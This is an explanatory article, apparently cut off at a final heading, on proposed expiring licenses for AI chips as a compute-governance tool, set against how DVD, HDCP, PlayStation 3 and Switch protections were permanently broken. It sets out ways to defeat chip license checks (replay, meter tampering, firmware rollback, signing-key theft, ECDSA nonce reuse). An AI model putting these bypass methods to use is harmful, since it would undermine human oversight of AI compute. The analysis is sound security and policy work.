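# Expiring licenses for AI chips and the lessons of permanent DRM unlocks

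## What is an expiring chip license?

An expiring chip license is a short digital message that allows one specific chip to do a limited amount of work or run for a limited time. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows drastically until its owner gets another. Several researchers have proposed such licenses for the specialised chips that train and run large AI models, mostly so that governments can keep some control over the chips after they are sold.

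Expiring chip licenses are related to digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks companies use to limit what customers do with products they have bought, such as copying a film or running unapproved software on a games console. Consumer locks have often been broken permanently. Once someone finds a flaw in a console and publishes a way to exploit it, owners who follow the method can run unapproved software from then on. This is a one-time unlock, a break that keeps working with no further effort from the attacker. An AI chip with an expiring license is instead locked by default. It does no useful work without a current license, so it needs a new one each time the old one expires.

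Chip licenses depend on digital signatures. The license issuer signs each license with a secret signing key, and the chip contains the matching verification key. The verification key can be used to test whether a signature is genuine but not to create one, so someone who cuts the chip open and reads the key still can't forge a license. The license check is the part of the chip that runs this test and halts the chip if it finds no valid license. It may be dedicated circuits or firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip.

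*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a sample license. It is a small file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and permits 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under eight days. A chip's usage allowance is the amount of work it has left at any moment, and renewal means getting a new license when the old one is used up.

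In attestation, the chip instead sends the issuer a signed report on its identity, firmware and state. The chip signs with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key. An issuer could require this report before granting the next license, for instance to confirm that the owner has installed current firmware. But attestation only provides information, so a chip that attests and needs no license will keep running whatever its reports contain.

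In this field, "license" also has an older meaning: an export license is a government's permission to ship goods abroad. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the digital license that a chip reads. An export license is needed only once, before shipment. If the buyer later resells the chip to a forbidden customer, the government has grounds for legal action but may never find the chip. A digital license would still matter after delivery, because the new holder would soon need another one.

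### Origins and purposes

Two reports from January 2024 put the idea forward. In one of them, *Secure, Governable Chips*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "operating licenses" enforced by a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would let the chip run only with valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

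Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, called their version "offline licensing" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). The license can reach the chip by any route, so the chip needs no network connection. A meter counts how much the chip is used, and the chip's performance is throttled when the licensed allowance runs out. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a chip with an expired license in the RAND version falls back to 1% of its computing performance.

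Petrie then worked out two designs. The first, from 2024, was meant to be the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips that customers already own. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the second, which moves the check into the silicon and repeats it thousands of times across each chip, because he had come to think that a skilled physical attack on a single weak point might defeat firmware.

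These authors had different aims for the license. Aarne, Fist and Withers focused primarily on export controls. They suggested an early firmware version for chips bound for places where diversion is likely, with the chip license tied to the terms of the export license. They also hoped that dependable locks would let the United States relax broad export bans that cost its chip firms business. Petrie adds theft and smuggling to the list. A stolen chip would soon stop working, and a smuggler would have to keep filing false applications to keep the chips working. The lock cannot detect false applications, so Petrie relies on random inspections to find missing chips, after which the regulator stops granting licenses for them.

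The most ambitious purpose is to halt dangerous AI training altogether. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists offline licensing as part of a global "pause button", a system to prevent training runs above an agreed amount of computation. Petrie likewise wants regulators to be able to withhold licenses widely if a frontier system shows very dangerous capabilities. But a license that counts clock cycles can only turn a chip on or off and cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a weather forecast. Finer control would need additional mechanisms that the 2024 design deliberately omits.

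Who should issue the licenses is also an open question. Petrie argues against having chipmakers do it, because they might grant doubtful requests to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal, but he would let them distribute licenses that a regulator has approved. For an international agreement, he suggests that several parties sign each license, so that no government could grant one alone.

A license meant to stop thieves or smugglers faces much weaker opponents than one that underpins a treaty. O'Gara and colleagues repeat the CNAS report's division of attackers into three groups: those who spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, those who spend heavily but in secret, and those who spend very heavily and don't mind being discovered. Petrie's 2025 design is meant mainly to stop a secret project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and he treats an openly hostile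 state as the harder, "ambitious" case. A license could therefore work well against smuggling but be worthless for holding a major power to a treaty.

### Why the chip stops by default

A government could, in principle, disable a stolen chip by sending it an order to shut down. But the person holding the chip has every reason to block that order, and could do so by unplugging a network cable. Petrie points out that no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection.

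The designs get round this by making chips need new licenses to keep working. Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch", an engineering term that comes from machines that stop when the operator lets go of a handle. In his 2025 design, the usage allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on. A valid license raises it, each authorised operation lowers it by one, and at zero the circuits it governs halt. The issuer can therefore cut off a chip by no longer granting licenses for it, without having to find the chip or get a message to it.

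A chip whose license is not renewed keeps running until its current allowance is spent, and an owner who has saved unused licenses can run it for longer. To prevent hoarding, Petrie (2024) proposes requiring attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before the regulator grants more. Expiring licenses have no effect on chips that have no license check, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are producing growing numbers of these while the research continues. A network failure or the loss of the issuer's signing key would prevent renewals, stopping lawful owners' chips as well as smugglers'.

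### What an attacker can go for

The appeal of expiry is that, unlike with the console, one successful attack should not be enough. An attacker who gets a chip running would have to defeat the scheme again each time the license lapses, for as long as the chip is worth using. The comparison with DRM depends on whether that is true.

In 2025, Petrie made a claim that sounds similar but is different. Defenders of computer systems usually have to win every time, while an attacker needs to win only once. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because an attacker must get past every one of the thousands of security blocks on a chip without damaging it. Repeating the blocks across the chip makes the first break harder, but it gives no reason to think the break would stop working later. If someone permanently disabled the blocks, the chip would stay open, much as an unlocked console does.

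How much expiry helps depends on which part of the scheme an attacker targets. One target is the license itself. If the cryptography is sound, an attacker cannot realistically forge a license without the signing key, so attacks are more likely to use genuine ones. An owner might reuse an old license as if it were new (a replay) or load one license onto thousands of chips. Serial numbers and chip identities are meant to block such copying. A front company might also lie to the regulator to get a license. Expiry limits the benefit of lying, as its supporters hope, because each successful application allows only a limited amount of use before the company must apply again and risk exposure.

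Attackers could also target the issuer's signing key. Anyone who steals it, or bribes someone to leak it, can issue and renew valid licenses for every chip that accepts that key. Petrie would make theft harder by requiring signatures from several regulators and, in the later design, would limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys. Neither measure makes a stolen key expire the way a license does.

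The remaining target is the license check, and Petrie lists several ways to attack it. An attacker could load altered firmware, or an older genuine version from before the check existed. Tampering with the wiring might keep the meter from counting, and some ways of using the chip may never trigger the comparison between use and allowance. The attacker might also disable the mechanism that halts the chip. Chips normally reject altered firmware because it lacks the manufacturer's signature, so the manufacturer's signing key needs as much protection as the license issuer's. If the check is gone, a license's expiry date has no effect. This case looks most like a console whose DRM has been broken.

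A hobbyist may need to unlock only one console, but O'Gara and colleagues estimate that frontier AI developers typically train on more than 100,000 high-end chips. An attack that needs a specialist and a laboratory for each chip is therefore of limited use to a rival developer. Petrie worries most about attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. A software flaw could allow this, but cutting into chips one at a time is probably less of a concern unless the attacker needs only a few.

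### How close the designs are to use

O'Gara and colleagues wrote their report after an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They describe research on licensing AI chips in hardware as "nascent". In April 2026, Ansari, a researcher at the University of Chester, rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-step scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". Ansari placed hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing under "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

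Ansari gives remote disablement a second rating of "speculative" on political grounds, since many states would object to a foreign power being able to shut down their computers. Ansari rates a scheme of periodically renewed certificates "near-term" if it builds on security features that commercial chips already have, but "requires R&D" if it has to resist serious adversaries with physical access to the hardware. As of April 2026, no AI chip on the market had an expiring license of this kind, though Ansari worked from published literature and would have missed an unannounced project inside a chipmaker.

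Supporters had hoped for faster progress. Petrie guessed in April 2024 that a firmware proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six, because Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, already appeared to have the necessary security features. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop their hardened module, and Ansari, citing them, adds four more years before enough of the world's chips would contain it. Petrie was estimating how long the work would take once a chipmaker took it on, so the absence of a prototype two years later does not show that he misjudged the engineering.

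Some commercial products resemble expiring chip licenses. Intel On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a precedent, requires customers to buy licenses before they can use certain features of a processor. NVIDIA supplies license servers for its software, including a kind that runs inside a customer's private network with no outside connection, where staff load the licenses by hand. Administering licenses on disconnected machines is therefore already familiar. However, Aarne, Fist and Withers caution in the CNAS study that manufacturers do not typically design commercial on-chip security to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip itself.

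## How does a chip check a license and use it up?

In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, a chip that powers on first goes through secure boot, which confirms that the manufacturer signed the firmware. The firmware then looks for a license in the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Ideally, this memory would hold several licenses, so that the chip could go from one to the next without interrupting its work.

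The license names its chip by a device ID, and its serial number serves as a license ID. The firmware accepts the license only if it passes four tests:

1. The device ID matches the chip's own.
2. The license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is a reasonable number (not a negative one, for example).
4. The signature fits the rest of the license and comes from the issuer's signing key.

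The firmware checks the signature with the issuer's verification key, which Petrie puts inside the firmware. An owner who replaced the key would alter the firmware, so secure boot would fail.

If no license passes, the chip reports an error, requests more licenses and does no computing until it gets one that passes. If a license passes, the firmware records its ID as used and then adds its allowance to a meter. It must record the ID before the work starts, or an owner could interrupt the chip partway and load the same license again. The chip then runs normally while the meter counts down the clock cycles. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another license.

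Other designs would leave an unlicensed chip partly usable. O'Gara and colleagues note that it could lose a single ability, such as memory transfers, and keep the rest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions, or requiring a license only for particular ones, such as very large training runs. These options burden lawful owners less, but they require the chip to distinguish between types of work. Petrie deliberately left out that ability to keep his design simple.

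### What the meter counts

A meter could count almost anything a chip does regularly. The list from O'Gara and colleagues includes arithmetic operations, data moving to and from memory, data passing between chips, energy use and running time. Some of these reveal more about the work than others. Heavy traffic between chips suggests a job that spans many of them, whereas energy use and clock cycles mostly show how busy a chip is.

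Petrie chose to measure use in clock cycles. Every AI chip can count them, and they correspond closely to running time, which keeps the rules simple. A chip probably also has several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. The drawback is that a cycle uses up the same amount of the license whether the chip's arithmetic units are busy or idle. Two owners with identical licenses could therefore get quite different amounts of computing from them, depending on how well their software uses the chip.

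Al Ramiah and colleagues would count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in AI training, because they want to limit the size of training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats FLOP and clock time as alternatives for a firmware license. A FLOP count is closer than clock time to what a treaty would restrict, but a developer with enough chips could stay within each chip's allowance and still complete a very large run. The issuer would therefore also have to track the total it had granted to each owner.

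Current chips already count most of these things. Nvidia's H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic to other chips, according to Ansari. But these counters exist for debugging and tuning performance, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset them. A licensing meter would have to be outside the owner's control and reset only under set conditions, such as when the chip accepts a new license. Ansari thinks adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest way to meter AI chips, but also the weakest against a determined attacker.

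### Recording used licenses

Checking the license ID works only if the chip keeps a reliable record of the licenses it has used. Without one, an owner could reuse a single license forever. Standard flash memory is a poor place for the record because an attacker can usually write to it easily. The chip could sign the record to prevent crude edits, but an owner could still save a copy of the memory, use a license and then restore the copy. The old record would still have a valid signature, so the chip would accept the license again.

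Petrie proposes using eFuses, tiny links inside the chip that an electric current can permanently blow. He suggests recording licenses with the same kind of one-way counter that chips use for rollback protection, which stops owners from reinstalling older firmware. However, chips may not have many spare eFuses. He guesses that "10s or 100s" of bits might be free, and he could not tell from public documents how many the H100 has.

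A hundred fuses can record only a hundred steps, because each step blows a fuse that can't be switched back. Ordinary memory can switch bits on and off in different combinations, so ten bits are enough to count to 1,023. O'Gara and colleagues call the fuse method unary counting and consider it practical only for rare events, such as activating a license.

Suppose a chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A license for 10^15 cycles would then last about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days, compared with nearly eight days for the slower chip in the earlier example. In five years of constant use, the chip would use about 268 licenses and need a fuse for each. If it has only 100 spare fuses, each license must last about 18 days, so the allowance must rise to roughly 2.7 × 10^15 cycles. The number of spare fuses on an existing chip may therefore set a minimum license term.

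Restarts also use up fuses. In the 2024 design, the rest of a partly used license is lost when the chip powers off, so the next start needs a new license and a new fuse. If an operator shut a chip down once a week, it would use up 100 fuses in less than two years, even if each license was good for months. The firmware would then have no way to record another license, so it would have to either stop the chip permanently or accept licenses that the owner could reuse.

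Saving the remaining allowance would avoid this waste, but the allowance changes more than a billion times a second, and flash memory is slow and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the allowance at intervals, perhaps hourly, and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the final value when the power fails. They also suggest rounding up the recorded use by a fixed amount at every start. If that amount covers all the work a chip could have done since the last save, an owner gains nothing by timing a power cut, though lawful owners would lose a little of their allowance at each restart. Either way, the saved value has to be in memory that the owner can't rewrite, or the owner could use the same trick of restoring an old copy.

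### Requesting a license with a nonce

The 2024 paper includes a fallback for chips with no secure memory to spare. Each time it starts, the chip sends a request containing random data and accepts only a license that answers that request, instead of checking the license against a record of old ones. Petrie made this the main method in his 2025 hardware design.

When the chip powers on, a circuit generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it to the issuer, probably through the owner. The issuer signs a license for that nonce and returns it. The circuit checks the signature with a verification key that the manufacturer wired permanently into the chip, and confirms that the license is for the nonce it just sent. If both checks pass, the circuit adds to its usage allowance, which starts at zero at every power-on. A chip has thousands of these circuits, each with its own nonce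 and allowance.

Replaying an old license fails because it was issued for an old nonce. Restoring the chip's memory doesn't help, since the chip keeps no list of used licenses. After a restart, the chip generates a new nonce.

This depends on nonces never repeating. Petrie uses 128-bit nonces, which have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. He assumes a million chips with a thousand circuits each, and two licenses a day per circuit for five years. He puts the total at 36 trillion licenses and the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one at about 1 in 10^25. His assumptions give 3.65 trillion licenses, so the chance is about ten times smaller. Even using his higher estimate, an attacker who generated a million nonces a second for a year would have about three chances in a trillion of finding a match.

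A more realistic worry is that the numbers may not be random. If an attacker could make the generator repeat itself, old licenses would work again. The 2025 design can combine several sources of randomness, so that biasing one is not enough. But the quality of a random number generator is hard to verify, so Petrie also describes a version without one.

In that version, the nonce consists of the circuit's ID and a count of the licenses it has used. The circuit stores the count in antifuses, in which a high voltage creates a permanent connection. One license a day for five years makes 1,825, so Petrie allows about 2,000 bits per circuit. Existing chips might have far fewer bits free for a firmware update to use, but a new chip can be designed with enough. The weakness is the voltage supply, which is outside the antifuse memory and which an attacker might be able to disable. The count could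 then get stuck on a number for which the owner already has a license.

Nonces also create more work for the issuer and the owner. Under the 2024 design, an owner can collect licenses in advance and load them when needed, but a chip that uses nonces needs a reply from the issuer every time it powers on. The exchange can still happen offline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions delivering licenses on a physical drive, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would let people handle the exchange. With nonces, however, someone must carry the requests out of the building before bringing back the licenses.

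The requests could be a security concern. Petrie estimates that the nonces total only about 10 kilobytes, but an operator who keeps a data center disconnected to protect its secrets may not want to send out random-looking numbers, because it is hard to show that they contain no hidden data.

### Expiry by work or by date

Both of Petrie's designs make a license expire after a certain amount of use rather than on a set date. A license for 10^15 cycles is still good for all of them after being stored in a file. An owner with ten of these licenses could store them for a year and then run the 1.7 GHz chip for 68 days without asking for more. In the 2025 design, an idle chip also keeps its allowance as long as the power stays on, because only operations reduce it. In the 2024 design, an idle chip keeps its allowance only if its clock stops when there is no work to do.

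This is a weakness for an issuer that wants to stop chips in an emergency, because the issuer can calculate how much computing is still possible after renewals end, but not when it will happen. An expiry date would remove this uncertainty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes an expiry date among the details a license could carry, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes licenses with a time limit.

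However, a dated license needs a clock that the chip's owner can't set, which is difficult to provide. NVIDIA's software licensing system refuses a license to any machine whose clock differs from the license server's by more than ten minutes, to stop customers from winding their clocks back. The check also blocks customers whose clocks are wrong by accident, often because they did not adjust when daylight saving time began or ended.

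Comparing two clocks is useful only if the owner can't change both. A chip that works offline has no outside clock to compare against, so it needs a trustworthy one of its own. O'Gara and colleagues outline a real-time clock built as a counter that only moves forward and constantly corrects its speed for temperature and pressure. The clock would need a battery to keep time while the chip is unplugged, such as during shipping, and they would put the battery inside a protective enclosure.

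An attacker might try to slow such a clock by changing the conditions around it or interfering with its power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could respond to suspicious sensor readings by deleting the secret keys it uses for licensing or identification. This would make it very risky for attackers to experiment on a chip they need, but a faulty sensor could also cause a lawful owner's chip to delete its keys.

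A license could also combine a work limit with a date, allowing a fixed amount of work but setting a deadline for the chip to activate it. This would stop the owner from saving licenses for years, and a clock that drifted by a few minutes would hardly matter. A nonce achieves some of this without a clock, since a license can't be older than the request it answers. But it doesn't limit how long a chip can stay switched on with an unused allowance.

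### Copying, hoarding and lying

The device ID stops an owner from sharing one license between chips only if it is unique and very hard to change. Where a chip has no such ID, Petrie suggests generating a random one and storing it in secure memory. Owners must still be able to read the ID, because they need it to apply for a license. The protection depends on the security of the memory, because an attacker who could rewrite the ID could give many chips the same one and share a license between them. Nonces make direct copying useless, because each chip accepts only a license that matches its own nonce.

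Petrie accepts that tampering with the meter is hard to prevent in general. Like the earlier RAND report, he suggests that the chip take several readings and compare them, and he adds that a mismatch must carry a penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance. But different meters on a healthy chip may not agree perfectly, so the test has to tolerate some difference, and an attacker could try to stay within that margin. Losing one allowance is also a fairly mild penalty for someone who can apply for another. The comparison is most useful against large-scale attacks, where the same modification has to work reliably on thousands of chips for weeks.

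An owner can stockpile licenses without tampering with the chip. Space for several licenses lets lawful owners continue a long computation while they wait for a renewal, but it also makes stockpiling easy. If the issuer requires attestation, and the chip's reports show which licenses it has used, the issuer can limit how many unused licenses an owner has at one time. It still can't cancel licenses it has already granted.

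With nonces, an owner can't keep a license for use after the next restart. The owner could still build up a large allowance on a running chip by requesting one license after another, so the issuer would have to limit how much it grants. That limit is hard to enforce with random nonces, because they don't identify the chip they came from. A company with 1,000 approved chips might send in nonces from 1,000 other chips and get working licenses for them. To prevent this, the issuer would need additional proof of identity, such as attestation. The version with a counter makes the limit easier to enforce, because its nonce includes the circuit's ID and the license works only on that circuit.

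The last problem is false applications. A license obtained through one passes every test because the issuer signed it, so someone has to check what applicants say. Petrie imagines that owners might apply through a web portal or even by email, on a form that could ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making license renewal depend on reports of a chip's activity or location. Petrie would consider packaging that reveals tampering, to help with the random inspections he proposes.

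Inspectors could catch large-scale smuggling by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a company has moved 100 of its 1,000 chips to another country. An inspector who picked 20 chips at random from the company's records and asked to see them would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one missing. If the company had moved only ten chips, the chance would fall to about 18%, though it would rise with each further inspection. This works only if inspectors can get into the building, so an issuer might reasonably refuse to license chips in places where they can't.

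## Why did the best-known DRM breaks last?

The best-known breaks of consumer DRM lasted for three reasons, often in combination. In some systems, every device depended on the same secret, so a single disclosure exposed them all. In others, the maker could not change the faulty code or key in devices it had already sold. And once someone had made an unencrypted copy of a film, people could watch that copy without a licensed player.

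An expiring license would have done nothing about copied films. It might have helped on a games console if the license check still worked after the break.

### DVD encryption

Film studios developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) so that people could play a DVD but not copy it. Hundreds of manufacturers held licenses to build CSS into players and computer drives, according to *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), the Southern District of New York's ruling in a lawsuit that eight studios brought after the system failed.

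Each player contained a few secret player keys. Each disc had its own disk key, stored in 409 encrypted copies, and each copy matched a different player key. A player decrypted whichever copy it could and used the disk key to unlock the film. In principle, the studios could respond to a leaked player key by leaving the matching copy off future discs.

The remedy was useless because the encryption itself was weak. Stevenson (1999) analysed anonymously posted CSS code in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* and found that anyone with one working player key could work out others. He could also recover a disc's key without any player key. Every disc carried a short check value that let a player confirm it had the right disk key, and Stevenson could calculate the disk key from this value in under 18 seconds on a home computer. CSS keys were 40 bits long, to comply with US export rules,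 so there were about 1.1 trillion possible keys, but his method needed only around 34 million steps.

According to *Cease And DeCSS* (Parker, 1999), the break became news on 1 November 1999. A free Windows program called DeCSS could save a decrypted film to a hard drive, reportedly at about ten minutes per gigabyte. The court later found the copies virtually identical in quality to the originals.

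The studios could not repair CSS without abandoning the players people already owned, which could not have read discs with new encryption. DeCSS would also have kept working on every disc already sold. The studios went to court instead and won an order that barred the defendants from posting DeCSS or linking to it. But many other sites already offered the program, and the defendants had linked to them after an earlier, temporary order barred posting.

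### The HDCP master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel, encrypts video sent between devices, such as a disc player and a television. It also lets each device confirm that the other is licensed. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that a central authority uses one secret master key to generate every device's private key.

A device's public key is a sequence of 20 ones and 20 zeros. Its private key is a list of 40 large numbers. When two devices connect, they exchange public keys, and each adds up the 20 numbers in its own private key whose positions hold a one in the other's public key. The authority chooses the private numbers so that both devices get the same total, which they use as a shared secret.

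HDCP relied on addition, which is simple to build into a chip but made the system easy to break. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that each pair of public and private keys gives an attacker a set of simple equations about the master key. With 40 suitable pairs, an attacker could solve the equations in seconds. In the paper's tests, a random batch of 50 pairs contained a suitable 40 about 99.9% of the time. An attacker could get the pairs by taking devices apart or by becoming a licensee, since manufacturers could buy 10,000 pairs for $16,000.

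HDCP could block individual stolen keys. Devices that send video check a revocation list and won't work with any device whose public key is on it. But someone with the master key can make a new key whenever the authority blocks an old one. There are about 138 billion possible public keys, and blocking them all would also block every genuine device.

Crosby and colleagues recommended abandoning the scheme, which television makers had yet to adopt, but the industry went ahead with it. On 14 September 2010, a report appeared that the master key was on the internet (Prince, 2010, *Intel HDCP Crack, Stuxnet Worm Research Top Security News*). Intel confirmed two days later that the key was real.

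Many people assumed that an insider had leaked the key. In *The master key*, a conference talk in December 2024, segher and Wanda said they had derived it themselves from public sources and cheap hardware, then posted it anonymously. This is only their own account, but it fits the 2001 prediction. If it's true, the authority could not have kept the master key secret even by guarding its own copy perfectly, because the devices it licensed exposed enough information to reconstruct the key.

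Intel offered no technical fix. TechSpot quoted a spokesperson who pointed to several hundred licensees that would continue to use HDCP, and to legal action against anyone who sold equipment to defeat it. *Reposted* (2012), a cryptography blog's analysis of HDCP version 2, describes the replacement that followed, which uses standard encryption. But a new version can't repair the televisions and players that support only the old one.

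The HDCP key leak probably did less practical damage than the CSS break. *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an assessment that pirates would need custom hardware to exploit the key, whereas DeCSS was only software. Princeton CITP expected large electronics firms to keep paying for licenses and using HDCP. Some potential users, especially companies that can be sued, may therefore not exploit a break even if it is permanent.

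### The PlayStation 3 signing keys

Sony's PlayStation 3 is a closer parallel to a chip license because it relied on digital signatures. The console needed only verification keys to check Sony's software, so taking it apart should not have helped anyone forge a signature.

Sony exposed its signing keys by using the same number for every signature, although its signature method, ECDSA, requires a new secret random number each time. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) presented the mistake at a hacker conference on 29 December 2010.

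An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, R and S. The signer calculates R from the secret random number m, and then calculates S from this formula, in which e is a digest of the signed data and k is the signing key:

S = (e + kR) / m

An outsider knows R, S and e but not m or k, and one equation isn't enough to find two unknowns. If the signer uses the same m again, R also stays the same, and a second signature provides a second equation. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

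m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

With m known, the first formula gives k. Sony had distributed the signed software to its customers, so the attackers could get the keys without breaking into Sony.

A few days later, George Hotz, a hacker already known for his work on the iPhone, published the console's root key. Anyone could use the key to sign software as if they were Sony, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). Sony sued Hotz and later settled.

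Sony could not easily withdraw the key because of how the console starts. It loads a series of programs, each of which checks the next, and the table in bushing and colleagues' slides lists two at the bottom that Sony could neither update nor revoke. Sony could update most of the programs above them, but the bottom layer would still trust signatures made with the exposed key. Owners who wanted to run unapproved software also had good reason to refuse Sony's updates.

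Attackers could sometimes undo even an installed update. Earlier in 2010, Sony had patched the flaw behind a separate attack that used a USB device. Attackers then used a leaked Sony service program to return consoles to older firmware that still had the flaw. Rollback protection is meant to prevent such downgrades, but it only helps if the manufacturer has a safe newer version to keep the device on.

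### The Nintendo Switch start-up code

The Nintendo Switch break relied on a flaw in the first code that the console's Nvidia Tegra processor runs, rather than on a stolen or shared secret. This code is in read-only memory. In 2018, Katherine Temkin of the hacking group ReSwitched reported the flaw, which let someone with access to the USB port take control of the processor before it applied its security restrictions.

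The manufacturer can make small corrections to the start-up code (the bootROM) at the factory by setting fuses on the chip. It then blows another fuse that blocks further changes, which stopped both attackers from altering the code and Nintendo from repairing it. Temkin (2018) concluded in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that "no bootROM update is possible" for devices already in customers' hands.

Designers of chip licenses face a difficult choice. A license check built into permanent circuits is hard for an attacker to replace, but the manufacturer can't fix flaws in it. Firmware is easier to repair, but attackers have more opportunities to replace it.

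Nintendo was able to fix new consoles. Newly sold units reportedly had a factory correction by July 2018, according to Orland's *Nintendo reportedly rolling out new, more hack-resistant Switch hardware* (2018). Later versions of the processor also removed the flaw, according to Prado's *Breaking the console*, but the millions of earlier consoles remain vulnerable.

NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that an attacker needs physical access to the device. This requirement hinders a thief or spy who wants to break into someone else's console, but not the console's owner, whom DRM is supposed to restrict. The holder of a smuggled AI chip would be in the same position as the owner.

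### What an expiring license would have changed

Requiring DVD players to renew a license every month would not have stopped DeCSS, because it ran on ordinary computers and did not need a licensed player's approval. The copies would also have kept playing, since they were ordinary video files. An expired license could have disabled a player, but people no longer needed a licensed player to watch the films.

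An expiring license would not have helped against the HDCP break either. A manufacturer of illegal recording equipment could have used forged HDCP keys and left out the license check. Even if HDCP had required every device to get a new private key each year, anyone with the master key could have made those keys too. The authority would also have had to replace the master key, but old devices could not accept a new one. Blu-ray's replaceable keys were an attempt to avoid this problem.

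Expiry could have made more difference to a console, because the owner needs the machine to keep working to play games. But if the PlayStation 3 had needed a new license from Sony every week, and Sony had signed these licenses in the same faulty way as its software, attackers could have calculated the license signing key and issued their own licenses indefinitely.

A properly protected license key would have stopped attackers from forging licenses, but they could still have used the exposed software keys to sign system software without the license check. Sony's weekly license would have remained effective only if the check had been in a part of the console that altered software could not change or bypass.

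An attacker can take control of a Nintendo Switch before it loads Nintendo's operating system, and so could easily have removed a license check from that system. A check in separate circuits might have survived. If those circuits had stopped the processor whenever the license ran out, whatever software it was running, a hacked Switch would still have needed genuine licenses.

Petrie's 2025 design for AI chips puts the license check in circuits of this kind, but the design has not been tested. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is a more direct precedent for a check that restricts what a chip can do.

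The Switch case also shows that having to repeat an attack is not always a serious obstacle. The exploit runs as the console starts, so the owner has to repeat it after each full shutdown, but this takes little effort once someone has published the method. Expiring licenses are meant to make attackers repeat their work, which discourages them only if the work is expensive, unreliable or likely to get them caught.

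A check can also keep working after a device's locks are broken if it runs on a computer the attacker doesn't control. Prado notes that anyone who breaks the locks on a PlayStation 4 loses access to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service. Sony runs that service on its own computers, so it can still refuse a modified console. But an AI chip can do its most valuable work without any service from the license issuer, so if someone bypasses its license check, the issuer may have nothing else to withhold.

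### Copying content and using a machine

DVD encryption protects information, which is easy to copy. At the speed Parker reported, a full 4.7-gigabyte DVD would take about 47 minutes to decrypt. Once one person has done this, any number of people can copy the result without understanding the attack, owning the original disc or having a compatible player.

Console games are a partial exception. The person who copies a game only has to do the work once, but each player needs a way to run the copy, such as a console with its locks broken or a computer program that imitates one.

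A chip license controls whether a chip can keep being used. Unlocking one AI chip makes that chip usable but gives no computing power to anyone without the chip. Its results, such as a trained model, may be easy to copy, but producing more of them requires the chip to keep running.

The number of machines matters much more for locked chips than for a film, because copying an unlocked film takes no skilled work. Suppose a developer has 100,000 locked chips, and each takes an hour of skilled work to unlock. Unlocking them all would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people. If the method lasted for only one license term, the developer would have to do it all again at the next renewal.

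Film DRM also has a harder technical task than chip licensing. A DVD player must be able to decrypt the film, so the player contains everything its owner needs to unlock the film. An AI chip can check a license without containing the issuer's signing key.

The PlayStation 3 had the same advantage and lost it through careless signing. A license issuer would have to avoid that mistake across the trillions of licenses that Petrie's 2025 design would need. If the issuer used ECDSA and repeated a random number in just two signatures under one key, anyone who obtained both could calculate the key. Some signature methods avoid this by deriving the number from the message and the signing key.

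Chip licenses do share one weakness with film DRM, because a method of attacking either one is information that can be copied. The HDCP master key is a table of 1,600 numbers of 56 bits each, about 11 kilobytes in total, which is small enough to post as text on a website. A stolen license signing key or a program that disabled the license check could spread just as easily, and might unlock 100,000 chips with little more effort than one. However, a break for AI chips would be useful only to someone who had the chips, whereas DeCSS was useful to anyone with a computer and a DVD.

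## What happened when games and software had to renew their licenses?

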